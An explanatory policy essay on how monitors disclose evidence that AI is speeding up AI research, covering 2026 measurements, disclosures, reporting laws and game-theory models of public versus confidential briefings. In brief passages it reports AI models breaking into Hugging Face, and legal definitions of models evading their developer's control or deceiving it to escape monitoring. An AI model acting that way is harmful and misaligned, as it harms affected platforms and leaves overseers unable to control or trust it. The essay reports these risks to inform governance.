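# Public Announcements and Confidential Briefings as Ways to Disclose Evidence of AI Acceleration

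## What is evidence of AI acceleration, and who decides who hears it?

AI acceleration is the use of AI systems to speed up AI research itself. Companies that build AI models use them to write code, run experiments and monitor the training of newer models, so each generation helps to make the next. In *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Helen Toner and colleagues use the term "AI R&D automation" for any use of AI that makes this work go faster. Some researchers expect the gains to compound through recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs a better version of itself, that version designs a better one, and so on. In GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a policy paper from September 2026, Alan Chan and colleagues warned that such a loop could compress years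 of AI progress into months or less. Others regard AI in the laboratory as one more software tool.

Evidence of AI acceleration is data suggesting that AI systems are speeding up AI research and development. A monitor is any body that holds such evidence and decides how to disclose it. A recipient is a government, developer or other party that receives the monitor's message and decides what to do. The monitor can make a public announcement, which every recipient sees, knowing that the others see it too. It can also give a confidential briefing to chosen recipients, on the understanding that they will not pass it on. Doing both, at the same time or in sequence, is called two-track disclosure.

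### What the evidence consists of

One kind of evidence is the share of research work that AI does. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported this share for the company itself. As of August, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, with people giving only high-level supervision. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how staff carried out each task, and a separate copy of Claude rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. More than 90% of the work involved AI at least as a collaborator, and none of it ran with full autonomy.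 Because Claude was rating work that Claude had helped to do, there is reason to trust the steep rise more than the exact level.

The share of work done by AI also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If AI did its 26% instantly and the remaining 74% went exactly as before, one step after another, the whole would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The actual speedup could be larger, because AI also helps with the other 74%, or smaller, because an experiment that is ready to run may still have to queue for computing power.

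OpenAI instead counts hours of AI agent time. By mid-August its research teams used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every human workday, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. By late November the figure was nearly six, up from half a day early in the year, as ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) reported from a letter by Britain's AI Security Institute. Agent hours measure what goes into research, and a company can use many of them on work that produces nothing. In the September instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said that overall progress probably lags behind such counts. Its agents also perform unevenly. They finish 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in November in *AI agents ace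 79% of training-run checks*.

The length of the tasks that AI completes alone is a second kind of evidence, and it has the longest record. METR, a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, California, measures how long software tasks take skilled people, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The newsletter Understanding AI lists 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The increase is 180-fold, or about seven and a half doublings in 35 months. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) puts the average since 2019 at one doubling every six months, and notes that some analysts find one about every four months since 2024.

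The test is nearing the limit of what it can measure, because few of its tasks take people several days. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra writes that she had guessed AI's measured time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, and was startled to see it reach 12 hours by February. She did not take the 12 hours literally, because the test has few very long tasks, and for many of those the human time was estimated, not measured.

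Estimates of how much faster models are improving come closest to measuring AI acceleration. The figure that dominates the current debate, a rough doubling, comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, quoted those words in a December letter to a House of Commons committee and added that Anthropic broadly agrees (White, 2026).

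Part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of an index, designed by the research group Epoch AI, that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

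### Why outsiders depend on disclosure

Outsiders can see almost none of this evidence. Anyone can test a model that is on sale, but developers use their newest models internally first, and some never go on sale. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic revealed it had a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, then its strongest known system. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that someone who plots only public models can defend the view that progress made one jump and otherwise kept its old pace, but that view fails when internal models are added to the chart.

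Evidence of AI acceleration may become harder for outsiders to see. Field interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies and universities and asked what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, four expected a public release. A company may gain more by keeping such a model for its own research than by selling access to it.

CSET called the information now available "patchy" and almost entirely dependent on what companies volunteer. Even an invited evaluator faces conditions on what it can see and publish. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that a redaction existed and whether a conclusion depended on it. When the Commons committee asked for the missing material, White refused because it could help other developers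 go faster, but conceded that the refusal makes METR's work hard to verify.

### How a warning can be wrong

A warning can overstate acceleration, and the METR estimate could do so for three reasons. First, Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic had a rather slow stretch before late 2025, and a slow baseline makes later progress look faster. Second, METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. To explain the drop, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Third, the index uses tasks with clear answers, which much research lacks.

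Faster progress can also have causes other than AI doing the research. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures show a speed-up since 2023, but the pattern fits the arrival of reasoning models, a change of technique in which models work through a problem at length before answering. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. Staff impressions are a poor guide to the size of the speed-up. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times, roughly six times METR's estimate for the company's models.

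Reassurance can be wrong too, and it has a worse record in 2026. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The staff survey behind it had too small a sample and too coarse questions to provide much evidence about risk. In August, Anthropic announced that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2 and admitted that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's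 own early warning threshold.

More data may not settle disagreements about AI acceleration. The experts at CSET's workshop held different assumptions about how AI research works, so the same data could leave each camp's view unchanged. A monitor can therefore usually report only a probability, and recipients with different prior beliefs will draw different conclusions from it.

### Monitors and recipients

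Developers are the best-informed monitors of AI acceleration, but they also have the most at stake. They are tempted to withhold evidence for fear of helping competitors, and to exaggerate it to impress investors. Independent evaluators such as METR have less at stake and can sometimes compare companies. METR had access to the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). But a company that dislikes what an evaluator publishes can refuse to give it access again.

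The remaining type is the state institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In late November its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned the Prime Minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which his office published. Such an institute can draw on the authority of the state, and its ministers have a say in who else hears its evidence.

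Of those who might receive the evidence, the developers' home government can do most. GovAI lists measures that only that government could impose: auditors inside the companies, compulsory reporting of how far AI has taken over research, a limit on how fast capabilities grow, and the option of shutting down dangerous experiments. Allied governments have fewer laboratories to regulate, but they can share incident reports and press for a treaty. Burnham, for example, called for a G20 deal in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

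The news might bring a rival state to negotiate limits, or it might convince that state that it is about to lose for good. Chan and colleagues warn that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke international conflict. Rival developers could slow down together, or they could copy the methods that a report shows to work. States with no frontier developer cannot steer the research, but they can prepare hospitals, power grids and labour markets for its results. The public can vote and protest, and it can check the monitor's reasoning if it gets the data as well as the conclusion.

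### Four ideas from game theory

How a recipient responds to the news often depends on what it expects other recipients to do. Information design, a branch of economics, studies how a sender should choose who learns what in such cases. It provides most of the tools for comparing announcements with briefings.

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If a monitor shows two developers the same finding in separate meetings, each knows the finding but not that the other knows it. Even if one finds out that the other knows, the other may be unaware of that. If the monitor instead showed them the finding together, each would see the other learn it, and it would be common knowledge between them.

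Actions are strategic complements when each recipient gains more from acting if the others act too. Suppose two developers are each considering a three-month pause. For each developer, carrying on is worth 0, pausing together is worth 2, and pausing alone is worth −1 because customers leave. If a developer thinks the other will pause with probability p, its expected payoff from pausing is 2p − (1 − p), which is positive only when p is above one third. A race has the same structure, because a developer that expects its rival to hurry has more reason to hurry. Actions are strategic substitutes when each recipient gains less from acting if the others act. For example, if three allied governments could each build a tool for verifying a treaty, and one tool would serve them all, a government that expects another to build it will not pay to build its own.

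A signalling scheme is a rule, fixed in advance, for which message each recipient gets in each state of the world. Suppose acceleration is dangerous in 20 cases out of 100, and a government gains 2 by stepping in when the danger is real and loses 1 by stepping in when it is not. With no message it stays out, because it would gain 40 and lose 80 by stepping in every time. The monitor then adopts a rule of warning in all 20 dangerous cases and in 40 of the 80 harmless ones, where the data look worrying. A government that steps in at every warning gains 40 and loses 40, so it is just willing to comply. With 50 false alarms, it would do better to ignore the monitor.

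That limit is the obedience condition, which requires that a recipient told to act be at least as well off acting as not acting, given what the message reveals. It limits how much a monitor can exaggerate a warning, even for a good cause. The calculation assumes that the government knows the rule and that the monitor follows it, which is a strong assumption for an organisation writing its first such warning under pressure.

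A monitor with several recipients can send them all the same message, which economists call public persuasion, or send each one its own, which they call private persuasion. The obedience condition has to hold for each recipient separately, and it depends on what that recipient believes about the others as well as about the danger. A developer that gets a private warning and a request to pause will ask whether the acceleration is real and whether its competitors got the same request.

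## How has such evidence been disclosed so far?

In 2026 monitors tried most of the available forms of disclosure. Anthropic made a public announcement in June. Three outside experts briefed American senators privately in September. In November Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to the Prime Minister, who released the letter a day later.

### Anthropic's report of 4 June

Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and company co-founder Jack Clark, on 4 June 2026. The report uses public benchmarks and previously unreleased internal data. It mentions no earlier briefing of any government. If there was none, ministers got the findings at the same time as rival developers, investors and journalists.

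Anthropic reported from internal data that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that the second figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would have without it, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

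The company also tested whether Claude could judge what to try next, which is the part of research that people still mostly do themselves. It picked 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Various Claude models saw the session up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's step was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. Anthropic acknowledged that this choice of moments favours the models, since each one contains a human mistake. It added in a footnote that the models won only about 20% of the time at 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well.

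Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, and said it expected that it would also slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so. It argued that a lab stopping alone would change who was in the lead but accomplish little else. It promised to bring policymakers, researchers and other companies together to discuss the problem, and to publish the results.

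Journalists overstated Anthropic's request within a day. In *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company was urging an industrywide pause, when it had asked for the option of one and a way to verify that everyone had stopped.

Opinions of the report varied widely. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, called it arguably the most important development of a turbulent month for the company. Scientific American's headline, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, added that critics weren't convinced. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control* raised the possibility that the warning was "bluster". It noted that a few weeks earlier Anthropic had described its Mythos model as too powerful to release,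 and that the company was itself teaching AI to build AI.

Sceptics charge that the warning was marketing. A company that warns its product may soon improve itself is also telling investors that the product is very good. Nolan noted that Anthropic, then valued at almost $1 trillion, called for restraint while preparing to sell shares to the public.

The timing weakens what a reader can infer from the fact that such a report was published. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research a lot. If the company would publish a dramatic report either way, its publication should not change that estimate. If the company would always publish when the speed-up is large, but only one time in three when it is small, the investor should raise the estimate to 75%. The closer a share sale is, the more reason there is to assume that the company would publish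 either way.

The contents are a better reason for trust than the fact of publication. An advertisement would have left out the 20% result and the admission that the code figure misleads. METR's November assessment also supported the direction of the claim, but Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, pointed out that Anthropic had commissioned it and that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors. METR published it 13 days before Anthropic planned to go public, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders can't use the assessment to confirm or refute the marketing charge.

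Recipients of the evidence have not responded with the slowdown that Anthropic described in June, in which several well-resourced labs in different countries would stop under the same conditions and check on one another.

### The Senate briefing of 16 September

In early September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic and wrote in a viral post that neither company took the dangers of AI seriously. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, pointed to the post in a letter inviting his colleagues to a private briefing in Washington. Axios, which had seen the letter, published the details a week ahead in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026). The briefing was planned for 16 September, from 4 to 5 p.m., on Capitol Hill. The speakers would be Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI; Max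 Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI; and Ajeya Cotra of METR.

The meeting was public knowledge, and only what people said there was private. Stan (2026) noted in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. Cotra was the speaker closest to first-hand evidence, because she had helped to investigate an incident earlier in the year in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Sanders had announced that incident and the wider danger to humanity as the subjects, so evidence of AI acceleration took up at most part of the hour.

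Three days after the briefing took place, Cirrone (2026) reported in the Fox Business article *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* that Tegmark thought concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington. Fourlis (2026) reported in the Greek HuffPost article *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* that Hinton attended the closed meeting and told people as he left that there was perhaps one year left to set limits.

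That remark gave the public a conclusion without the reasoning that senators had presumably heard. According to a software-generated summary above Fourlis's article, Hinton also warned about recursive self-improvement and proposed a law requiring shutdown mechanisms in advanced models, and Senator Rand Paul objected out of concern for innovation. The summary carries a notice that it may contain errors, so this is thin evidence. If the summary is right, a news site in Athens published a disagreement between a witness and a named senator within six days.

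On 23 September, within a fortnight of the briefing, Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Sanders already backed legislation to pause AI development when he called the briefing, so he is unlikely to have needed persuading. On 29 September, however, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. Neither report links its news to the briefing. Some senators may have changed their minds at the briefing, but if they did, there was no public sign of it that voters, developers or other governments could respond to.

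Sanders had held a public event in the spring. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) describes a panel of about 75 minutes that he livestreamed from the Capitol on 29 April. Tegmark spoke there too, as did the AI researcher David Krueger of the University of Montreal and, by video link, scientists from Beijing. Anyone in either country could watch, and could know that people in the other country could watch too. The September meeting could create common knowledge only among those who attended. The two events differ in too many other ways, including the Hugging Face incident and Coxon's resignation, to be a test of the two formats.

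### The letter of 29 November

The British disclosure was faster and left a fuller record. On Saturday 28 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, spoke to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. According to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he pressed both men on what they were seeing in their own research, how concerned they were about the pace of progress and what governments should do. The four-page letter from the AI Security Institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, is dated Sunday. On Monday Burnham quoted it to the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the Prime Minister, and asked the institute to publish it that afternoon. The letter went online ten minutes after his press release.

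In the passages that The Straits Times quoted, the directors wrote that recursive self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. They added that there was "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

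On the same day, the AI Security Institute published a companion piece for general readers. Its *Technical primer* explains the feedback loop, gives reasons why progress could slow down as well as speed up, and discusses what evidence would help governments and the public track it.

This disclosure was private first and public about a day later. The institute wrote to the head of its own government, who decided when to publish the letter. Because the four-page letter was ready to publish overnight, the institute probably wrote it with publication in mind. A letter meant to stay secret might have named companies or described test results more bluntly.

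Publishing the text also let people compare it with what politicians said. Burnham told MPs that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", a firmer claim than the directors made in their sentence about being highly uncertain. He also read that sentence out and added that he didn't wish to be alarmist. What Amodei and Hassabis told him stayed private, and the press release says only that his conversations with the institute and the companies suggested AI development could soon involve little or no human input.

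Burnham responded at once, though mostly with plans and promises. He set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. He wants an agreement, the "Manchester Compact", based on four principles, one of which is that developers are open about what they know, so that governments and the public hear about the risks. The institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, and other countries will be able to call on its expertise.

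On the day of publication, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted this. Burnham had questioned him two days earlier, but a company is unlikely to replan a training run of that size over a weekend, so the letter probably had little to do with the delay. Anthropic also took this step alone, which it had said in June would accomplish much less than a joint step.

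Parliament waited longer than the Prime Minister. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete on 7 September that it had asked in July for time with the institute, and that nobody had confirmed the request until that week.

### What the law sends to officials and what it makes public

Burnham could only ask the companies to be transparent. In Britain, developers' disclosures to the government on such matters rest largely on voluntary commitments, and a letter on the UK Parliament website asked ministers whether those were still enough after the Hugging Face incident. Companies can refuse such requests, as Anthropic did in December when MPs asked for the evidence that METR had to leave out.

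California, New York and the European Union have written reporting duties for AI developers into law, but none requires them to disclose AI acceleration as such.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk.

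The Act also covers models used only inside a company, where AI acceleration happens. A company's published framework must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The Act makes these summaries confidential briefings by exempting them from California's public records law and requiring the office to limit access to them.

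A summary could mention acceleration, but the Act doesn't require it. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the model contributes in one of a few ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight or evading its developer's control. A doubling in the speed of research makes some of those harms more likely, but it doesn't itself meet the definition. The duty covers "any assessment", so a company that has never studied how acceleration affects its control over its models has nothing to send on that subject.

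SB 53 does cover acceleration indirectly. A large developer must comply with its own framework, so if the framework contains a threshold for automated research, the company must apply it. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a violation. However, the developer writes the framework and could leave such a threshold out. The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it protects staff who work on safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the authorities. Those employees may be the most likely source of evidence that a company would prefer to keep quiet.

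Developers report critical safety incidents separately. They have 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services about an incident, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring if the deception happens outside a test and points to greater danger. Officials may pass these reports on to the Governor, the legislature or the federal government. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly account of the reports with names removed, which will not include the quarterly summaries on internal use.

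New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to the Californian text. The main differences are that developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and that an office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them and publish annual reports. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article by The Paypers, gives the maximum fine for a first violation as $1 million. Under both this Act and California's law, developers must publish their safety frameworks and report incidents to officials, but a rise in the pace of research is not a reportable incident. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, which will at least give outsiders regular access to the companies.

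The European Union's rules come closest to covering acceleration. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and the Code of Practice of July 2025 offers a voluntary way to meet them. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter gives the EU's AI Office its full safety framework and, by the time a model goes on the market, a detailed report on it. The company also reports serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The public gets only summaries of the framework and model reports, and only as far as these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

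Two provisions of the Code bear on AI acceleration. An appendix lists the ability to automate AI research and development among the model capabilities that signatories must consider when they look for systemic risks. Each company must also estimate in its framework when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier it has reached so far. A developer whose research had doubled in speed should move those dates forward, and the AI Office would see the change, but neither provision requires the developer to report the doubling itself. The model report also leaves an important gap. It is due when a model goes on the market, so a company may never have to file one for a model it keeps for its own research.

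The newest channel is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so an alert shared among the signatories might not reach either of the two leading AI powers.

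All these alert systems respond to an event, such as a theft of model weights, an injury or a model caught deceiving its developer. Acceleration instead appears as a trend that steepens over several months, so somebody has to decide when it is steep enough to report. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches RSI initiative* announced an $875,000 project on governing self-improving systems. One reason it gave was that there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring.

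In June OpenAI published a blueprint for American federal law, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) sets out and annotates. The blueprint would strengthen the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models and measuring recursive self-improvement. It would also write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and bar states from setting their own rules, so no state could fill a gap in the federal version.

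## What can a public announcement do that separate briefings cannot?

Most existing reporting channels run from one company to one office. A developer that sends California a summary of its risk assessments does not find out what its competitors sent, or whether they sent anything. For some decisions this makes no difference. A hospital preparing for faster AI progress only needs to know how fast progress is, and it can prepare whether or not other hospitals do. But when a developer considers slowing down, what it stands to lose depends on whether its competitors slow down too.

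### Two developers and a truthful monitor

Suppose a monitor reports only the truth, and two developers are deciding whether to slow their research. A developer that slows alone loses 2, because customers and staff move to its competitor. If both slow, each gains 1, because the danger falls and neither loses ground. A developer that doesn't slow gets 0. If a developer thinks the other will slow with probability p, it expects p − 2(1 − p), or 3p − 2, from slowing, so slowing is worthwhile only if p is at least 2/3.

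Now suppose the monitor has briefed both developers but can't tell either about the other because it promised confidentiality. Each thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the other was briefed, and knows that a developer without a briefing will carry on. Even if a briefed competitor were certain to slow, slowing would be worth 0.6 − 2 × 0.4, or −0.2. So neither slows, although both have seen the evidence and would be better off slowing together.

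A public announcement removes that ceiling of 0.6. Each developer knows that the other has heard, and if each expects the other to slow, slowing is worth 1. The announcement doesn't have to be certain to reach everyone. If each developer has a 95% chance of seeing it, and both know this, a developer that has seen it can still expect 0.95 − 0.1, or 0.85, from slowing.

Even if both developers already knew from their own records that AI research was speeding up, a public announcement would still matter because it changes what each knows about the other. Anthropic cannot have learned much about its own research from METR's November estimate. But the estimate gave every competitor and government the same figure, and each of them could see that the others had it.

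Joint slowing is now possible, but it may not happen. If each developer expects the other to carry on, each does better by carrying on, and the announcement has changed nothing. A developer with no idea what its competitor will do, and which therefore puts the chance that it will slow at one half, expects to lose 0.5 by slowing. For slowing to be worthwhile, something else has to raise that estimate to the threshold of 2/3 or lower the threshold. Anthropic said in June that it would expect to slow if others verifiably did so, which could raise its competitors' estimates. A government could lower the threshold, which is the loss from slowing alone divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from slowing together. If the government covered three quarters of the loss from slowing alone, that loss would fall to 0.5 and the threshold to 1/3.

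A public announcement can also lead developers to speed up together. If each developer expects the others to treat the announcement as the start of a race, they all have a reason to hurry at the same time. A monitor that wants developers to slow down together should therefore probably publish, along with the evidence, a concrete proposal for who would slow down, by how much, and how the others could check.

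A monitor could provide some of the benefit without publishing the evidence, by bringing both developers into one room or telling each of them the names of everyone it has briefed. Either step would raise the 0.6 to nearly 1. But a list of names works only if the recipients believe it, and an American and a Chinese developer may not both trust the same monitor, whereas they can each see a public document for themselves.

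Publicity can also help when only one party cares what the other does. In their survey *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2019) discuss a manager who wants a worker to make an effort. The worker's choice depends on what a supervisor does, but not the reverse. The manager gains by informing both in a way that links their actions. A monitor might be in the manager's position, with a developer as the worker and a regulator as the supervisor. The developer will slow down if it expects the regulator to step in, so it helps if the developer can see that the regulator has the evidence.

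### Why confirmations do not add up to an announcement

If developers are unsure what others know, the monitor could ask them to confirm. The economist Ariel Rubinstein examined this remedy in 1989, in a problem now known as the electronic mail game. The proof is easy to follow with the two developers above, A and B, and the probabilities from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge*.

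With probability 0.49 acceleration is dangerous, and the payoffs are as before. With probability 0.51 it is harmless, and slowing lowers a developer's payoff by 2 whatever the other developer does. The monitor tells only A, and only when there is danger. A's computer then automatically sends a message to B. B's computer confirms, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops at the first loss. Each developer sees how many messages its own computer has sent.

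- A's screen shows 0. There is no danger, so A carries on.
- B's screen shows 0. Either there is no danger (probability 0.51) or there is danger and A's message went missing (0.49 × 0.01, or 0.0049). B is 99% sure that there is no danger, and carries on.
- A's screen shows 1. A knows of the danger but has had no reply. Either its own message went missing, with probability 0.01, or B's reply did, with probability 0.99 × 0.01. It is slightly more likely that A's message never arrived, in which case B's screen shows 0 and B carries on. So the chance that B slows is below one half, short of the 2/3 that A needs, and A carries on.
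- B's screen shows 1. B has confirmed and heard nothing more. It is slightly more likely that the confirmation went missing than that A's next message did. If so, A's screen shows 1 and A carries on, so B does too.

The same reasoning applies to every higher number of messages. In about 90% of the dangerous cases, at least ten messages get through. Each developer then knows of the danger, knows that the other knows, and so on for several more levels, yet neither slows down.

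Real executives would probably stop worrying after the third or fourth confirmation. But the result does not depend on automatic e-mail. According to *Faulty Communication*, it also holds when messages are timed more realistically, and when more than two players meet publicly in groups but never all together. It may hold when players choose whether to communicate. A monitor that briefs American developers in Washington, European governments in London and Chinese laboratories in Beijing could face this difficulty even if some people attend two of the meetings.

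Private confirmation breaks down when a developer would lose more by acting alone than it would gain by acting together. But in the three-month pause described earlier, the threshold was only 1/3. A could therefore slow after one unanswered message, since the chance that B had received it would be just under one half.

Confirmations make coordination harder here. Suppose A sends a single message that has a 99% chance of arriving, and nobody replies. A can then be 99% sure that B knows, and B, on receiving the message, knows that A knows. Both can slow in 99% of the dangerous cases. If the system includes replies, a missing reply gives the developer waiting for it a reason to doubt, and that doubt spreads up the whole chain of messages. So a monitor confined to private channels would do better to brief each developer once, by a method both consider reliable, than to set up rounds of acknowledgement.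 A public announcement avoids the problem because nobody has to wait for a last message.

### How far a public message can persuade

So far the monitor has reported only what it knows to be true. It might also want developers to slow in doubtful cases, because it thinks safety is worth the risk of a needless slowdown. Bergemann and Morris study a similar problem in a game where a government wants two firms to invest, whatever the state of the economy. The game applies directly to developers deciding whether to slow.

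Acceleration is either real or not, with equal probability, and the two developers don't know which. Carrying on gives a developer a payoff of 0. Slowing gives 0.4 if acceleration is real and −1 if it is not, plus 0.2 if the other developer also slows, so the two decisions are strategic complements. With no message, each developer carries on, because even if the other slowed, the expected payoff from slowing would be −0.1, the average of 0.6 and −0.8. The monitor wants both to slow whether or not acceleration is real, and it chooses its signalling scheme to bring this about.

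The best rule always tells both developers to slow when acceleration is real. What remains is how often it can tell them to slow when acceleration is not real. Let f be the probability that it tells a given developer to slow in that case, and b the probability that it tells both. A developer told to slow weighs a gain of 0.4 + 0.2 when acceleration is real against a loss of f − 0.2b when it is not. The obedience condition is therefore

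f ≤ 0.6 + 0.2b.

If the messages are public, the developers always hear the same thing, so b equals f. The condition becomes 0.8f ≤ 0.6, so the monitor can induce slowing in the false state with probability up to 0.75. If the monitor instead draws each developer's message separately, b equals f², the condition becomes f ≤ 0.6 + 0.2f², and f can be at most about 0.70.

The difference arises because a developer sometimes slows alone under the private rule. Suppose acceleration is real in 100 cases and not in another 100. Each developer gains 100 × 0.6, or 60, from the real cases, so it can lose up to 60 in the others. Under the public rule a developer never slows alone, so it loses 0.8 per false alarm and will accept up to 75 of them. Under the private rule it gets about 70 false alarms, five fewer. In about 49 of them the other developer also slows, and the loss is 0.8. In the other 21 it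 slows alone and loses 1, which brings its total loss to about 60.

This advantage is small. If the other developer's choice made no difference, the monitor could induce slowing in only 40% of the false cases. The 0.2 bonus raises that to 70% with private messages and 75% with public ones. No bonus size makes the gap much larger, and at 0.3 it closes because the two developers would be just willing to slow together without any message. If the actions were strategic substitutes, private messages would do better than public ones. In a laboratory version of the game, *Persuading an audience* (Ziegler, 2023) found that under complements the advantage of public messages was larger than the theory predicts.

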